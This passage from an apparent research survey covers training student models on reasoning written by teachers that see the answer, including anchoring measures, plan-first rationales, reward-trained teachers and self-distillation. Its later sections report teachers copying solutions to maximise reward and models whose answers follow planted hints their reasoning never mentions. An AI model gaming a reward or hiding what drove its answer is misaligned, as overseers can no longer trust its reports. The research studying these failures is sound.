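With one random seed, the answer-conditioned difference between early and late traces was 22.0 points. The choice of problems explains 0.8 points of that, which leaves 21.2. The difference was 13.2 points with another seed and 18.0 with a third, so the average is 17.7. Subtracting 0.8 gives 16.9 points, which Lee and colleagues report as their main result. Late traces also did harm, since the student trained on them finished 8.6 points below its answer-blind counterpart.

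In a further experiment, the researchers edited each of the 438 early traces by deleting only the line that first states the answer, typically 1.4% of the text. The student's score rose from 64.2% to 88.8%. Most of the reasoning in these traces must have been fit to learn from once the early answer was gone, because removing one line could not have helped so much if the whole trace had been a worthless justification.

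The early line may do so much damage because the student learns to state an answer before it has one. The early answer is always right in the training traces, so the student gets little practice recovering from a wrong one. The test results fit this explanation. The student trained on early traces gave no usable answer to 15.4% of the problems, compared with 1.6% for the student trained on late traces. The student trained on all the answer-conditioned traces wrote longer texts than the student trained on answer-blind traces, although its training texts had been shorter. It was also 9.5 points less accurate on problems that both students finished.

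This student did learn to answer early. On problems that the original model and both students solved, 45.2% of its traces were answer-first, compared with 35.8% for the answer-blind student. Part of that gap arises because its traces are longer, which makes a window of one fifth of the trace larger. When the window is a fixed number of characters, the gap shrinks to between 2.3 and 4.4 points.

Developers can measure the answer-first rate before training. Across the eight models, the more this rate rose when the teacher saw the answer, the larger the later penalty tended to be (correlation 0.96). Lee and colleagues predicted the penalty for four of the models before evaluating their students. The prediction was almost exact for the Nvidia model (17.4 points predicted, 17.6 observed) but too low for Qwen3-1.7B (24.4 predicted, 29.8 observed). Eight models are a small sample, and it leaves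 out a ninth because both of its students fell below 5%. The smallest penalty, for a DeepSeek version of Llama, is hard to interpret because even answer-blind training lowered that model's score from 77.8% to 65.8%.

### Three measures of dependence on the answer

The position of the answer is easy to find when the answer is a number, but a page of advice or an essay has no single position. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) study these longer answers in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*. They wanted rationales that connect questions from a public chat site to polished answers from a strong model. They measured in three ways how strongly each rationale depends on the answer, which they call anchoring.

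Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's own vocabulary that turns up in the rationale:

$$A_{\text{lex}} = \frac{\sum_{w} \text{idf}(w)\,\min\big(n_r(w),\, n_a(w)\big)}{\sum_{w} \text{idf}(w)\, n_a(w)}.$$

The sums run over content words w that appear in the answer but not in the question. Here n_r(w) and n_a(w) are the number of times w occurs in the rationale and in the answer, and idf(w) gives rare words more weight.

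Trajectory anchoring is how much easier the rationale becomes to predict, token by token, for a model that can see the answer:

$$A_{\text{traj}} = \frac{1}{|r|} \sum_{t=1}^{|r|} \Big[ H(\cdot \mid x, r_{<t}) - H(\cdot \mid x, a, r_{<t}) \Big].$$

H is the entropy of the model's prediction for the next token. It is zero when one token has all the probability and large when the probability is spread over many tokens. The student will work under the conditions in the first term, and the teacher wrote under those in the second, so this score measures the mismatch between them most directly. To save computation, Peng and colleagues calculate the score at only five points in each rationale.

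Probabilistic anchoring is how much of the uncertainty about the answer disappears once a model has read the rationale:

$$A_{\text{prob}} = \frac{\ell(a \mid x, r) - \ell(a \mid x)}{-\ell(a \mid x)}, \quad \text{limited to the range from 0 to 1.}$$

Here ℓ is the answer's average log-probability per token. If the answer takes 2 bits per token to encode given only the question, and 1.5 bits per token given both the question and the rationale, the score is 0.25.

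A sound rationale can have a high probabilistic score, because a good derivation makes its conclusion predictable. For example, "Four boxes hold 24 pens and 9 are sold" makes the answer, 15, easy to predict. A low score could also mean that the rationale is vague or off topic. Peng and colleagues guarded against this by having a judge model check that each rationale still pointed to the same kind of response as the answer.

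### Telling the teacher to hide the answer

An obvious remedy is to tell the teacher not to give the answer away. Peng and colleagues tried a prompt that repeated this instruction three times, and a stronger one that added a threat of severe punishment for any leak. In the table, an anchoring score of 0 is the average for answer-blind rationales, and higher scores mean more dependence on the answer. The last row shows their own method, which uses a plan.

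| Instruction to the teacher | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Explain it, but hide it | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Explain it, but hide it or face punishment | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write an abstract plan first, then follow it | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Hiding the answer slightly lowered the overlap in words but raised trajectory anchoring by about 5 points. A text that has to avoid certain words still depends on those words. For example, a teacher that must explain the pen problem without revealing the 15 might multiply 4 by 6, mention the 9 sales and then change the subject. Someone who knows the answer can see why the subject changes there, but a student who doesn't know it has no reason to write that way.

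Peng and colleagues compare the effect to a finding from psychology that people told not to think of a white bear think of it more, because they have to keep checking for it. They suggest that a model similarly keeps track of the answer to avoid it. Tests of the model's internal activity could confirm this hypothesis, but Peng and colleagues leave those to future work.

The increase is also uncertain. When Qwen3-8B replaced the smaller model used for the table, trajectory anchoring rose only from 49.6 to 50.8 with the first prompt and to 50.4 with the second. In an earlier version of the study, which used a different measure, most of the increase disappeared after recalibration against answer-blind text. The researchers dropped that measure, partly because it tracked the length of the rationale. Across these checks, a ban on revealing the answer does not remove the rationale's dependence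 on it.

That seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' result, since they recovered most of the loss by instructing the teacher to save the answer for the end. But their instruction also required the teacher to derive the answer from scratch, which a strong model can do for a mathematics problem. A ban on hints only specifies what to leave out, and an open-ended chat question has no standard derivation that the teacher could follow instead.

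### Planning without the results

The method in the last row of the table, skeleton-guided reasoning, gives the teacher something to follow other than the answer. In the first stage, the teacher writes a numbered plan. Each line has one of eight tags, such as "plan", "infer", "evaluate" or "backtrack", and a short description of an operation that leaves out its result. In the second stage, it writes the rationale with one paragraph for each line. A plan for the pen problem might read:

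1. Plan: work out what "left" refers to.
2. Infer: find the number of pens in stock.
3. Infer: take away the sales.
4. Evaluate: check that the result is smaller than the stock.

The teacher can see the answer in both stages and can still use it, but the plan makes it less necessary as a guide. Peng and colleagues prove a limit on how much the plan can reveal about the answer. A choice among eight tags carries at most 3 bits, so the tags in a ten-line plan can carry at most 30 bits, in addition to whatever the descriptions and the length of the plan give away. That is little compared with a page of text, but it is enough to encode an AIME answer, a whole number from 0 to 999, which takes only about 10 bits. The limit does not cover the second stage, where the teacher can still copy from the answer.

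The researchers then trained students on 100,000 chat questions with each kind of rationale. In another variant, they first fine-tuned the teacher to write better plans and rationales. The table shows scores for Qwen3-8B. ArenaHard uses a judge model to score replies to difficult chat questions, MultiChallenge tests long conversations, and GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions.

| Training rationales | ArenaHard | MultiChallenge | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2025 |
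|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | – | 58.1 | 70.0 |
| Explain the answer | 50.8 | 38.2 | 49.5 | 33.3 |
| Hide it or face punishment | 52.8 | 33.0 | 51.2 | 33.3 |
| Plan first | 56.3 | 39.4 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
| Plan first, fine-tuned teacher | 59.5 | 41.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 |

Having the teacher write a plan before the rationale helped on every test. The two prompts that told the teacher to hide the answer often helped a little on single replies, but both lowered the MultiChallenge score for all four students. When the fine-tuned teacher mixed the plan into the rationale instead of finishing it first, the ArenaHard score fell from 59.5 to 52.2, so most of the benefit depends on keeping the plan and the rationale separate.

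Peng and colleagues attribute the fall on AIME from 70.0% to 33.3% largely to the mismatch between teacher and student. The main experiment can't show this, because it has no student trained on answer-blind rationales. The training questions also contained little competition mathematics, and rationales written with the plan prompt averaged only about 350 tokens. Li and colleagues' student lost ten points after training on short worked solutions, so brevity could account for part of the fall on AIME.

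A smaller experiment with 16,000 questions does include rationales written without seeing the answer. Training on them gave a score of 45.2 on ArenaHard, or 46.7 when the teacher wrote three and picked the best. Ordinary rationales, written with the answer in view, gave 44.0, which suggests that seeing the answer does little harm on chat questions. Plans raised the score to 48.2, and the fine-tuned teacher raised it to 55.1. Some of the last gain may come from the teacher's own training, which used reasoning from a stronger model.

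### What the correctness filter lets through

Every trace in both of Lee and colleagues' main training sets had passed the correctness filter, yet the students trained on them differed by 16 points. The filter checks only the final answer, so it can't detect whether that answer had already appeared in the second line or whether the teacher had copied it from the prompt. Checking each step might not help either, because an argument written backwards from its conclusion can consist entirely of valid steps.

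The filter can even increase the share of such text. A teacher that sees the answer nearly always ends on it, so its traces pass the filter on the problems where most traces written without the answer fail. In the mixture modelled on STaR, 45.8% of the traces for Qwen3-8B were answer-conditioned.

Searching for telltale phrases catches the most obvious cases, but removing them can have side effects. *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026) describes a teacher model that was given each patient's diagnosis and sometimes mentioned "the ground truth" in its reasoning. A student trained on this text corrected itself 0.83 times per response, compared with 0.28 for the teacher. After the researchers removed the contaminated traces, a new student corrected itself 0.15 times per response. Much of the first student's apparent self-correction was probably imitation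 of passages where the teacher's own reasoning conflicted with the given diagnosis.

A safer use of the answer is to sort text that the teacher has already written. In *SkillFactory* (Sprague, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a model attempts each question 64 times without seeing the answer and then writes comments on whether each attempt is right. The method uses the known answer only to label the attempts and discard mistaken comments. A program then joins wrong and right attempts into one trace that ends in success, so the corrections in it respond to real mistakes.

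### Why multiple-choice students could still gain

The teacher model in Wadhwa and colleagues' study was also given the answers, yet training on its short rationales raised student models' scores on three multiple-choice datasets. The order of the training text explains much of this gain. The best students gave the label first, which removed the mismatch with the teacher because both already had an answer when they started the rationale.

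Students that wrote the rationale first probably also chose an option within a few words, as their training texts did. Choosing this early hurts accuracy much more in competition mathematics, where the answer has to come from the working, than on a commonsense question that the student can often answer immediately. Seeing the answer also gives the teacher at most 2.3 bits of information, because the question already lists all five options.

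Lee and colleagues found no penalty from answer-conditioned rationales on multiple-choice tests. On GPQA-Diamond, the answer-blind student scored 37.6% and the answer-conditioned student 40.2%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, they scored 54.8% and 54.0%. Neither difference was distinguishable from zero. But both students had trained on mathematics problems, so the result does not show that answer-conditioned rationales for multiple-choice questions make good training data. The untrained model also scored only 41.9% on GPQA-Diamond, whereas Peng and colleagues measured its score on the same questions at 58.1%. Lee and colleagues' set-up may therefore have limited how much reasoning could affect scores.

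*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests such training data directly, on a task with only two possible answers. Four models were trained to judge whether an image makes a message persuasive, using rationales from teachers that knew the right label. These students scored between 72.5% and 75.7%, compared with 72.1% to 74.6% for students trained on labels alone. On an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, the rationales scored 91.6% against independently written ones, though any two texts about the same image and message would probably score high.

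## Teachers that hold the solution and fit it to the student

A teacher that sees the solution can focus on explaining it, but it can also harm its student by writing things that make sense only to someone who already has the answer. Whether an explanation helps depends on the student, since a step that one model can follow may be too large for another. Recent methods therefore use the student's own predictions to shape the explanation, or let the student write the text while a copy of the student that sees the solution scores it.

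### Predicting which explanation will help

Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, had one model explain questions to another. The student read the explanations in its prompt and did not train on them, so most of the results concern what a student can use immediately rather than what it retains. On the yes-or-no questions of StrategyQA, a student with 780 million parameters scored 58% with its own explanations and 63% with those of a larger model from the same family. The larger model got steadily worse as it received more of the smaller model's explanations.

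The researchers then limited how many questions the teacher could explain and let it choose which ones. From a few examples of the student's past behaviour, the teacher estimated the probability the student would assign to the right answer with the student's own explanation and with the teacher's. It explained the questions where it expected its explanation to raise that probability most. The student reached 71% accuracy when the teacher explained 40% of the questions, compared with 63% when it explained them all, because some of its explanations made the student do worse. But the teacher used the correct answers to choose, so it could withhold explanations that pointed to wrong answers. When it had to rely on its own answers, choosing the questions gained at most about 2 points with a fifth of them explained.

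To personalise the explanations themselves, Saha and colleagues showed the teacher examples of human explanations that had turned this student's wrong answers into right ones. The best score rose from 71% to 72.6%. A much larger teacher paired with a different student produced a gain of 2.4 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). A prompt alone seems to tailor explanations only slightly.

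One experiment comes closer to training. A student model with 7 billion parameters received up to ten examples in its prompt and then answered new questions on its own. Its accuracy reached 61.6% when the examples included the teacher's explanations and 59% when they included only answers. When the examples included the student's own explanations, accuracy fell as the number of examples increased.

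A teacher that can predict which explanations will help a student can also use those predictions to harm it. When the teacher explained questions in order from lowest expected benefit to highest, the student's accuracy fell to chance by the time the teacher had explained 60% of them. Giving the teacher false explanations to imitate lowered accuracy less, by about 2 points.

### The capacity gap

A student that has trouble following a much stronger model might learn better from a weaker teacher. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) reported this pattern, known as the capacity gap. Kajitsuka and colleagues accept that the gap exists but question how much it matters when choosing a teacher. The earlier comparison kept only the questions that both teachers answered correctly, which isolates the quality of their rationales but discards the stronger teacher's solutions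 to questions the weaker one missed. Some students were also larger than their teachers, which defeats the usual purpose of distillation.

Kajitsuka and colleagues restored each teacher's full set of right answers and used only students smaller than their teachers. They tested 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles. A task counted as showing the gap if the weaker teacher produced better students at the smallest sizes and its lead shrank or reversed with larger students. With teachers of 14 and 72 billion parameters, this happened in eight of the eleven tasks where distillation worked. With two 32-billion-parameter teachers, one writing short rationales and the other long ones, it happened in two of ten.

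In tasks where one teacher far outscored the other, such as sorting words and completing sequences of brackets, the stronger teacher's students did as well or better at every size. Much of that advantage came from the number of right answers the stronger teacher supplied, which was 1.3 to 1.8 times as many in those two tasks, and it largely disappeared when both teachers had to use the same questions. A strong teacher can therefore be the better choice even if its individual rationales are no easier to learn from. The counts of tasks are rough, because each test set had only about 100 questions and most results come from a single run.

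### Finishing a half-written solution

Comparing teachers by their average students hides differences between individual rationales. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, propose a test that scores one solution for one student before any training. They reveal the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a correct solution and let the student finish it several times. The solution's prefix recovery is the share of these attempts that end correctly:

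$$R_S(y) = \frac{1}{3K} \sum_{f \in \{0.25,\, 0.5,\, 0.75\}} \; \sum_{k=1}^{K} V\big(y_{\text{first } f},\, c_{f,k}\big).$$

Here y is the solution, c is one of the student's K = 4 continuations from a given point, and V is 1 if the completed text is correct and 0 otherwise.

The researchers chose 500 "fragile" solutions, on which the smallest student looked unlikely to succeed, and 500 "robust" ones of similar length. Three untrained Qwen3 students then tried to finish all 1,000. The table gives their recovery in percent.

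| Student's parameters | All solutions | Robust | Fragile | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 71.0 | 94.0 | 48.0 | 46.0 |
| 1.7 billion | 85.5 | 98.4 | 72.5 | 25.8 |
| 4 billion | 91.9 | 99.1 | 84.8 | 14.4 |

Every solution in the set is correct, yet the smallest student fails to finish the fragile ones about half the time. The difficulty lasts well into the solution, since the student's gap between robust and fragile solutions was 65.7 points after a quarter of the text, 48.9 after half and still 23.4 after three-quarters.

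Some of the narrowing across students follows from how the researchers chose the solutions, because text that is hard for one model will usually be less unusual for another. The score also lacks a baseline in which the student sees none of the solution, so a high value may mean that the student can follow the reasoning or that it could have solved the problem anyway.

Li and colleagues suggest using prefix recovery to decide when to train on the teacher's full set of next-token probabilities, which takes more computing resources than training on its text. This training raised the smallest student's score by 4.3 points on a set of olympiad problems and by 3.7 points (six problems) on a programming test. It lowered an 8-billion-parameter student's score by 1.0 point on the olympiad problems and raised it by 0.6 points on the programming test. The pattern matches the recovery scores, but the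 researchers updated all the parameters of the two smaller students and only small add-on matrices in the two larger ones, which could account for part of the difference.

A partial solution can also serve as a hint during training. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) combines such hints with reinforcement learning. The student sees one more slice of the reference solution in the next round if every attempt at a problem fails, and one slice less if any attempt succeeds. A solution written with the hint enters the training data only if it scores higher than all of the student's unaided attempts. The student then trains on this solution, which is in its own words, with the hint removed. STaR also removed its hints, but it revealed the answer whenever the model failed, whereas this method shows the student only as much of the solution as it needs.

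### A reward for explaining

*Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (Cetin, Zhao and Tang, 2025) trains the teacher itself to explain well. The teacher, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, receives a question with its full solution and writes the reasoning that connects the two. It writes 64 explanations per question and learns from their scores through the same kind of reinforcement learning as DeepSeek's R1-Zero.

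The scores come from a second 7-billion-parameter model in the role of student. A program places each explanation between the question and the solution, where the student's own reasoning would go, and records what the student would have predicted at every token. Write q for the question, e for the explanation and s for the solution. The solution term measures how probable the student finds the solution after reading the explanation:

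$$r_{\text{solution}} = \underset{t}{\text{mean}}\, \log P_S(s_t \mid q, e, s_{<t}) + \alpha\, \underset{t}{\min}\, \log P_S(s_t \mid q, e, s_{<t}).$$

The surprise penalty compares two sets of predictions for each token of the explanation, the teacher's with the solution in view and the student's without it:

$$r_{\text{surprise}} = \underset{t}{\text{mean}}\, D_t + \alpha\, \underset{t}{\max}\, D_t, \qquad D_t = D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_T(\cdot \mid q, s, e_{<t}) \,\|\, P_S(\cdot \mid q, e_{<t})\big).$$

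D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, defined as

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)},$$

where v runs over all possible next tokens. It is zero if P and Q agree and large if P often produces tokens that Q considers unlikely. When the teacher is certain of the next token, D_t is simply −log of the probability that the student gives it. The full reward is

$$r = r_{\text{solution}} - \lambda\, r_{\text{surprise}}, \qquad \lambda = 3,\ \alpha = 0.01.$$

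The penalty uses the same contrast as Peng and colleagues' trajectory anchoring. The small α terms keep one very hard step in a long text from being masked by many easy ones.

One training problem, finding the number of sheets needed to print N pages double-sided, shows why the penalty is necessary. The solution is (N + 1) // 2, where // means division with any remainder dropped. The scores in this table are invented and leave out the α terms.

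| Explanation | Solution term | Surprise | Reward without penalty | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries 5 pages and 4 pages, sees that halves round up, finds that adding 1 does this | −0.15 | 0.10 | −0.15 | −0.45 |
| Copies the solution word for word | −0.02 | 0.90 | −0.02 | −2.72 |

Language models readily repeat text they have just read, so if the teacher copies the solution into its explanation, the student will almost certainly reproduce it. Without the penalty, copying would earn the teacher the highest reward. But a copied solution teaches the student nothing about how to start from the question, because the student will have nothing to copy in a test.

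When Cetin and colleagues trained a teacher without the penalty, its "reasoning" for the printing problem was the finished solution, including the code and the closing remarks. A student trained on this teacher's output averaged 34.1% on three benchmarks, below the 39.2% it had scored before any training. A student whose teacher was trained with the full reward averaged 49.5%.

### How well the explanations teach

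The main comparison is with traces from the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. The questions and solutions were the same, but another model had tidied the DeepSeek-R1 traces, whereas the 7-billion-parameter teacher's explanations went into training unedited. The table gives the average percentage accuracy on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond.

| Training text | 7B student, 1,000 questions | 7B student, 17,000 | 32B student, 1,000 | 32B student, 17,000 |
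|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2 | 39.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 |
| R1's traces, tidied | 42.4 | 46.6 | 65.6 | 71.5 |
| Trained teacher's explanations | 47.4 | 49.5 | 71.4 | 73.2 |

The small teacher's explanations did better in every column, even when the student was more than four times the teacher's size. The margin is clearest with 1,000 questions. In the last column it is 1.8 points, of which 1.1 come from a single AIME problem.

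A teacher of the same size that learned to solve problems in the usual way, without seeing solutions, was much less useful. A student trained on that teacher's raw traces and then with reinforcement learning scored 38.6%, compared with 50.5% for a student trained the same way on Cetin and colleagues' explanations. A teacher that sees the solution can therefore teach well, even though simply asking a model to reach a known answer produced harmful traces in Lee and colleagues' experiments.

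The reward also predicts how useful an explanation is for training students, even before the teacher has been trained on that reward. Cetin and colleagues had the teacher write 16 explanations per question before reinforcement learning, ranked them by reward, and built one training set from each rank. The students' accuracy followed the ranking closely (correlation above 0.89). The top-ranked set alone produced 90% of the gain from R1's traces.

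The teacher was also useful on a task it had never trained on. It wrote explanations for 16,000 Countdown puzzles, and a student trained on these explanations did better than a model that was trained directly on Countdown with reinforcement learning and reached 50.8%. The teacher still needed a correct solution to every puzzle, which is easy to supply for Countdown but not for many other tasks.

The small teacher is not entirely independent of the large one. Before reinforcement learning, it trained briefly on traces derived from R1, and the student that supplied its rewards had also trained on them. Some of what the small teacher passes on may therefore be R1's way of reasoning, selected and adapted by the reward.

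The solution term measures how persuasive the explanation is to one particular reader, and the surprise penalty is meant to turn that into a measure of usefulness. Neither term measures accuracy. A false step lowers the score only slightly if the student would have taken it anyway and it doesn't lead away from the solution. The explanation also can't be a faithful account of how the teacher found the solution, because the teacher was given it.

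### A copy of the student that sees the solution

Cetin and colleagues' student still learns from text that another model wrote. On-policy self-distillation removes this difference by letting the student write. The teacher is a frozen copy of the original student, with a worked solution in its prompt. It reads the student's response and gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. For a question x with solution s and a response y of n tokens, the loss is

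$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_T(\cdot \mid x, s, y_{<t}) \,\|\, P_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big).$$

The teacher never writes an explanation, so the student can learn from the solution only through these probabilities. The method is attractive because it gives feedback on every token the student writes, including its mistakes, while a correctness reward gives one number at the end.

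In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) followed the solution through four stages to find out whether it reaches the student. They used competition mathematics and Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

The teacher can clearly use the solution when generating explanations. The researchers selected problems that a model had failed in all 12 attempts, then had it try again with different prompts. The table shows the percentage of new attempts that succeeded.

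| Model | Problem alone | With another problem's solution | With the right solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 2.9 | 1.1 | 40.5 |
| 4 billion | 1.1 | 1.7 | 64.2 |
| 8 billion | 0.0 | 1.4 | 58.6 |

Part of this success comes from copying. In an audit of the improved responses, a third closely reproduced the supplied solution, and fewer than half gave a self-contained derivation. The supplied solution also helped the teacher recover when a response had already gone wrong. The 8-billion-parameter model reached a valid answer from 63.0% of these flawed responses without the supplied solution and from 88.5% with it.

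A teacher can rescue a response without noticing the error, by solving the problem again. Qiu and Agarwal tested this with 200 pairs of partial responses per model. In each pair, one response was cut off before a mistake and the other after it. With the solution in view, the three models flagged only 13.0% to 25.5% of the faulty responses, and the two larger models flagged fewer than they did without it. Formatting may explain some of the failures, because the researchers couldn't parse 3% to 21% of the models' answers and counted those as wrong. But none of the three models got more than half of all the judgements right, which is the score a teacher would get by saying "correct" every time.

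In the next stage, the teacher encodes the solution in its token probabilities. Adding the solution changed these probabilities in every setting, but the changes had little to do with whether the student's response was correct. If they reflected correctness, the teacher should disagree with the student more on wrong responses than on right ones. In most settings, ranking responses by this disagreement separated right from wrong about as well as chance. In another test, the student wrote four continuations from a point just before an error. Choosing the continuation that the teacher favoured raised the eventual success rate from 57.4% to 63.1% for the smallest model, but made no reliable difference for the other two.

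### Gains without the solution

Students nevertheless improved in the third stage, transmission. Qwen3 models can write a long block of reasoning before they respond (thinking mode) or skip it, and the largest gains came when the teacher was in thinking mode and the student was not. These teachers had two advantages, thinking mode and access to the solution. To find the cause of the gains, Qiu and Agarwal trained a second set of students with teachers that were in thinking mode but saw only the problem.

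After 100 training steps, students trained without the solution scored higher on average across five competitions, by 15.2 points for the 4-billion-parameter student and 8.6 points for the 8-billion-parameter one. The smallest student's difference of 1.4 points was not distinguishable from zero. After only 20 steps, training with the solution had given an advantage of 1 to 2 points. Qiu and Agarwal call the pattern reasoning arbitrage because the student learns to do without thinking mode some of what the same model could already do with it.

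This transfer has limits. Some students trained for many rounds on a few problems that they had always failed with thinking mode off. They ended up solving these problems in only 3.2% to 7.2% of attempts with thinking mode off, but in 61.7% to 78.2% with it on.

The solution's effect is easiest to see when student and teacher are both in thinking mode. A teacher given only the problem then makes exactly the same predictions as the student does before training, so the loss is zero and any change must come from the solution. The standard method left students 1.9 to 3.6 points below their starting level after 100 steps. Purified OPSD, a variant that gives less weight to guidance that depends on the solution alone and keeps the targets close to the original model, left them 0.7 to 1.9 points above it. The solution can therefore help, but the standard method does not reliably pass that benefit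 to the student.

For the last stage, expression, the researchers had the teacher write verified corrections from points where the student had gone wrong, and trained the student on them. The student became better at predicting corrections for new questions, but when it had to continue from an error itself, it recovered no more often than a student trained by the standard method. Only 20 to 25 questions were available for this test, and the untrained model already got about nine in ten of them right, so there was little room for improvement. Training only on corrections also lowered the students' competition scores, by 7.3 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 2.4 for the larger one.

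### When the teacher receives a wrong answer

A teacher that relies on the supplied answer should make mistakes when that answer is wrong. Ma and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions by replacing the correct answer in the teacher's prompt with a random wrong one. The teacher then gave the supplied wrong answer on 59.1% of 44 science questions and 62.5% of 40 biology questions. Ordinary mistakes would produce that answer about 14% of the time. The samples are small, but the difference is large enough to show that the teacher often supports the answer it receives, even when it is wrong.

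Their alternative teacher is given no answer. It is the student model with a soft prompt, a series of a few hundred learned vectors placed before the question. Training on solved examples adjusts these vectors while the model's own parameters stay fixed. This teacher gave the planted answer 15.9% and 12.5% of the time, in line with chance, as expected, since it never saw that answer.

The choice of teacher mattered a great deal for one student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. It averaged 21.2% on four tasks before training, 22.6% after learning from a teacher that saw the correct answers, and 53.9% after learning from the soft-prompt teachers. Phi-4-mini, another small model, averaged 39.3%, 42.4% and 49.6% under the same three conditions, though in mathematics it did slightly better with the teacher that saw the answers.

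These results don't show that rationales are better when no model has had access to the answer. The soft prompts were trained on full worked examples, while the competing teacher was given only a short final answer. For two of the four tasks, a much larger model had also been given the correct answer when it wrote the reasoning in those examples.

### New skills, but few new facts

A student that learns from a teacher's probabilities might be learning new facts or better ways to use the facts it already has. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) separated the two with an artificial task. A "fact" was a table that assigned a random digit to every pair of digits, so a model could know an entry only by learning it. A "skill" was the ability to combine lookups in a branching calculation such as (a ∘ b) ∘ (c ∘ d), where the model must keep one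 result while it works out another. The students knew 20 tables and could follow simple chains of lookups. Some teachers knew five more tables, and others could also do branching calculations. These teachers had the extra knowledge or skill in their parameters, rather than getting it from their prompts as teachers in self-distillation do.

As before, the students wrote the responses and the teachers scored each token. Averaged over four models, students of the skilled teachers solved 79.1% of calculations with branching patterns they had never seen, while students of a teacher with no extra ability solved 0.7%. Students of the teachers with extra facts answered only 13.1% of single lookups in the new tables.

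Most of the difference comes from the direction of the loss. Tang and Yang's main experiments used reverse KL, D_KL(P_S ‖ P_T), which weights each token by the student's probability. Forward KL, D_KL(P_T ‖ P_S), weights it by the teacher's. Suppose the teacher gives the right digit a probability of 0.99 and the student gives it 0.001. A training step adjusts the score from which the student computes that probability, and the upward push on the score is

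$$\text{forward: } P_T - P_S = 0.989, \qquad \text{reverse: } P_S\left(\log\frac{P_T}{P_S} + D_{\text{KL}}(P_S \,\|\, P_T)\right) \approx 0.011$$

if the student puts the rest of its probability on digits that the teacher considers nearly impossible in equal measure. Forward KL pushes almost 90 times as hard. With reverse KL, a student that is confidently wrong hardly moves towards the fact it lacks.

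Switching to forward KL raised accuracy on new lookups from 11.0% to 54.1% for Qwen3-4B and from 33.0% to 94.1% for Gemma-2-2B. The student learned facts about equally well from its own text and the teacher's, but training on its own text usually helped with branching calculations.

Tang and Yang found a similar difference outside the artificial task, again with reverse KL. One teacher had learned the answers to 809 questions about events in 2026 and got 84.6% of them right, but its student's score fell from 11.3% to 9.6%. A mathematics teacher that scored 43.8% raised its student's score from 17.4% to 23.9% on 201 new competition problems, a gain of 13 problems. Ma and colleagues' results suggest a similar difference. They left out both the teacher and the data for one of their four tasks at a time. The student scored near its untrained level on the omitted task when that was science, biology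 or tool use, but when it was mathematics the student still reached 61.0%, compared with 16.4% before training.

The limit on facts does not apply to every teacher that scores a student's text. Qiu and Agarwal used forward KL, so the limit can't explain why the solution added so little in their experiments. Tang and Yang also cite *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), in which students learned facts from a copy of themselves that had extra information in its prompt. The limit also doesn't apply to ordinary fine-tuning on written rationales, because the standard loss on a teacher's text is, on average, equivalent to forward KL. The student can therefore learn both true and false claims that the teacher states in a rationale.

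## Whether faithful explanations teach better

A teacher's rationale can be accurate without being faithful. This seems to do little harm to a student that is learning a task, but it does much more harm to one that has to predict or imitate the teacher, because that student learns the wrong reasons for the teacher's behaviour. Training can make a model's explanations more faithful, but the improvement carries over unevenly to new situations and has not made models reliably better at their tasks.

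### Planted hints and edited reasoning

A model's text doesn't reveal what caused its answer, so researchers test faithfulness by adding a known influence to the prompt. Turpin and colleagues (2023) used remarks such as "I think the answer is (A)". If the remark changes the answer and the reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning is unfaithful. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka write in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) that such omissions were common, and that reasoning models did better in a 2025 study by Chen, Benton and colleagues but still had room to improve.

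Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, planted hints in SNLI questions for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. A second model that read gpt-oss-120b's reasoning detected only 12% of the cases in which a hint had changed the answer.

The test needs hints that change a model's answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that hints increasingly fail to do this with newer models, which leaves fewer cases to examine. They quote Anthropic's statement, in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, that it had no viable dedicated evaluation of reasoning faithfulness. But hints still work on some models, and the ones Hase and Potts used for training changed 35% of gpt-oss-120b's answers on MMLU.

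Another kind of test edits the model's reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, it did not depend on the edited part. Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested models this way, cutting their reasoning short or altering it. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* that models in the 2023 study sometimes ignored their reasoning entirely.

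Hao and colleagues combined the two ideas by planting the hint inside the reasoning. They asked three open reasoning models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each of the 50 requests had one item that nearly always appeared, such as Einstein in the list of scientists. They started the model's reasoning with an absurd reason (hatred of humans) or a plausible one (pseudoscientists have misused Einstein's name) to leave that item out, then asked the model why it was missing. The table gives percentages of responses.

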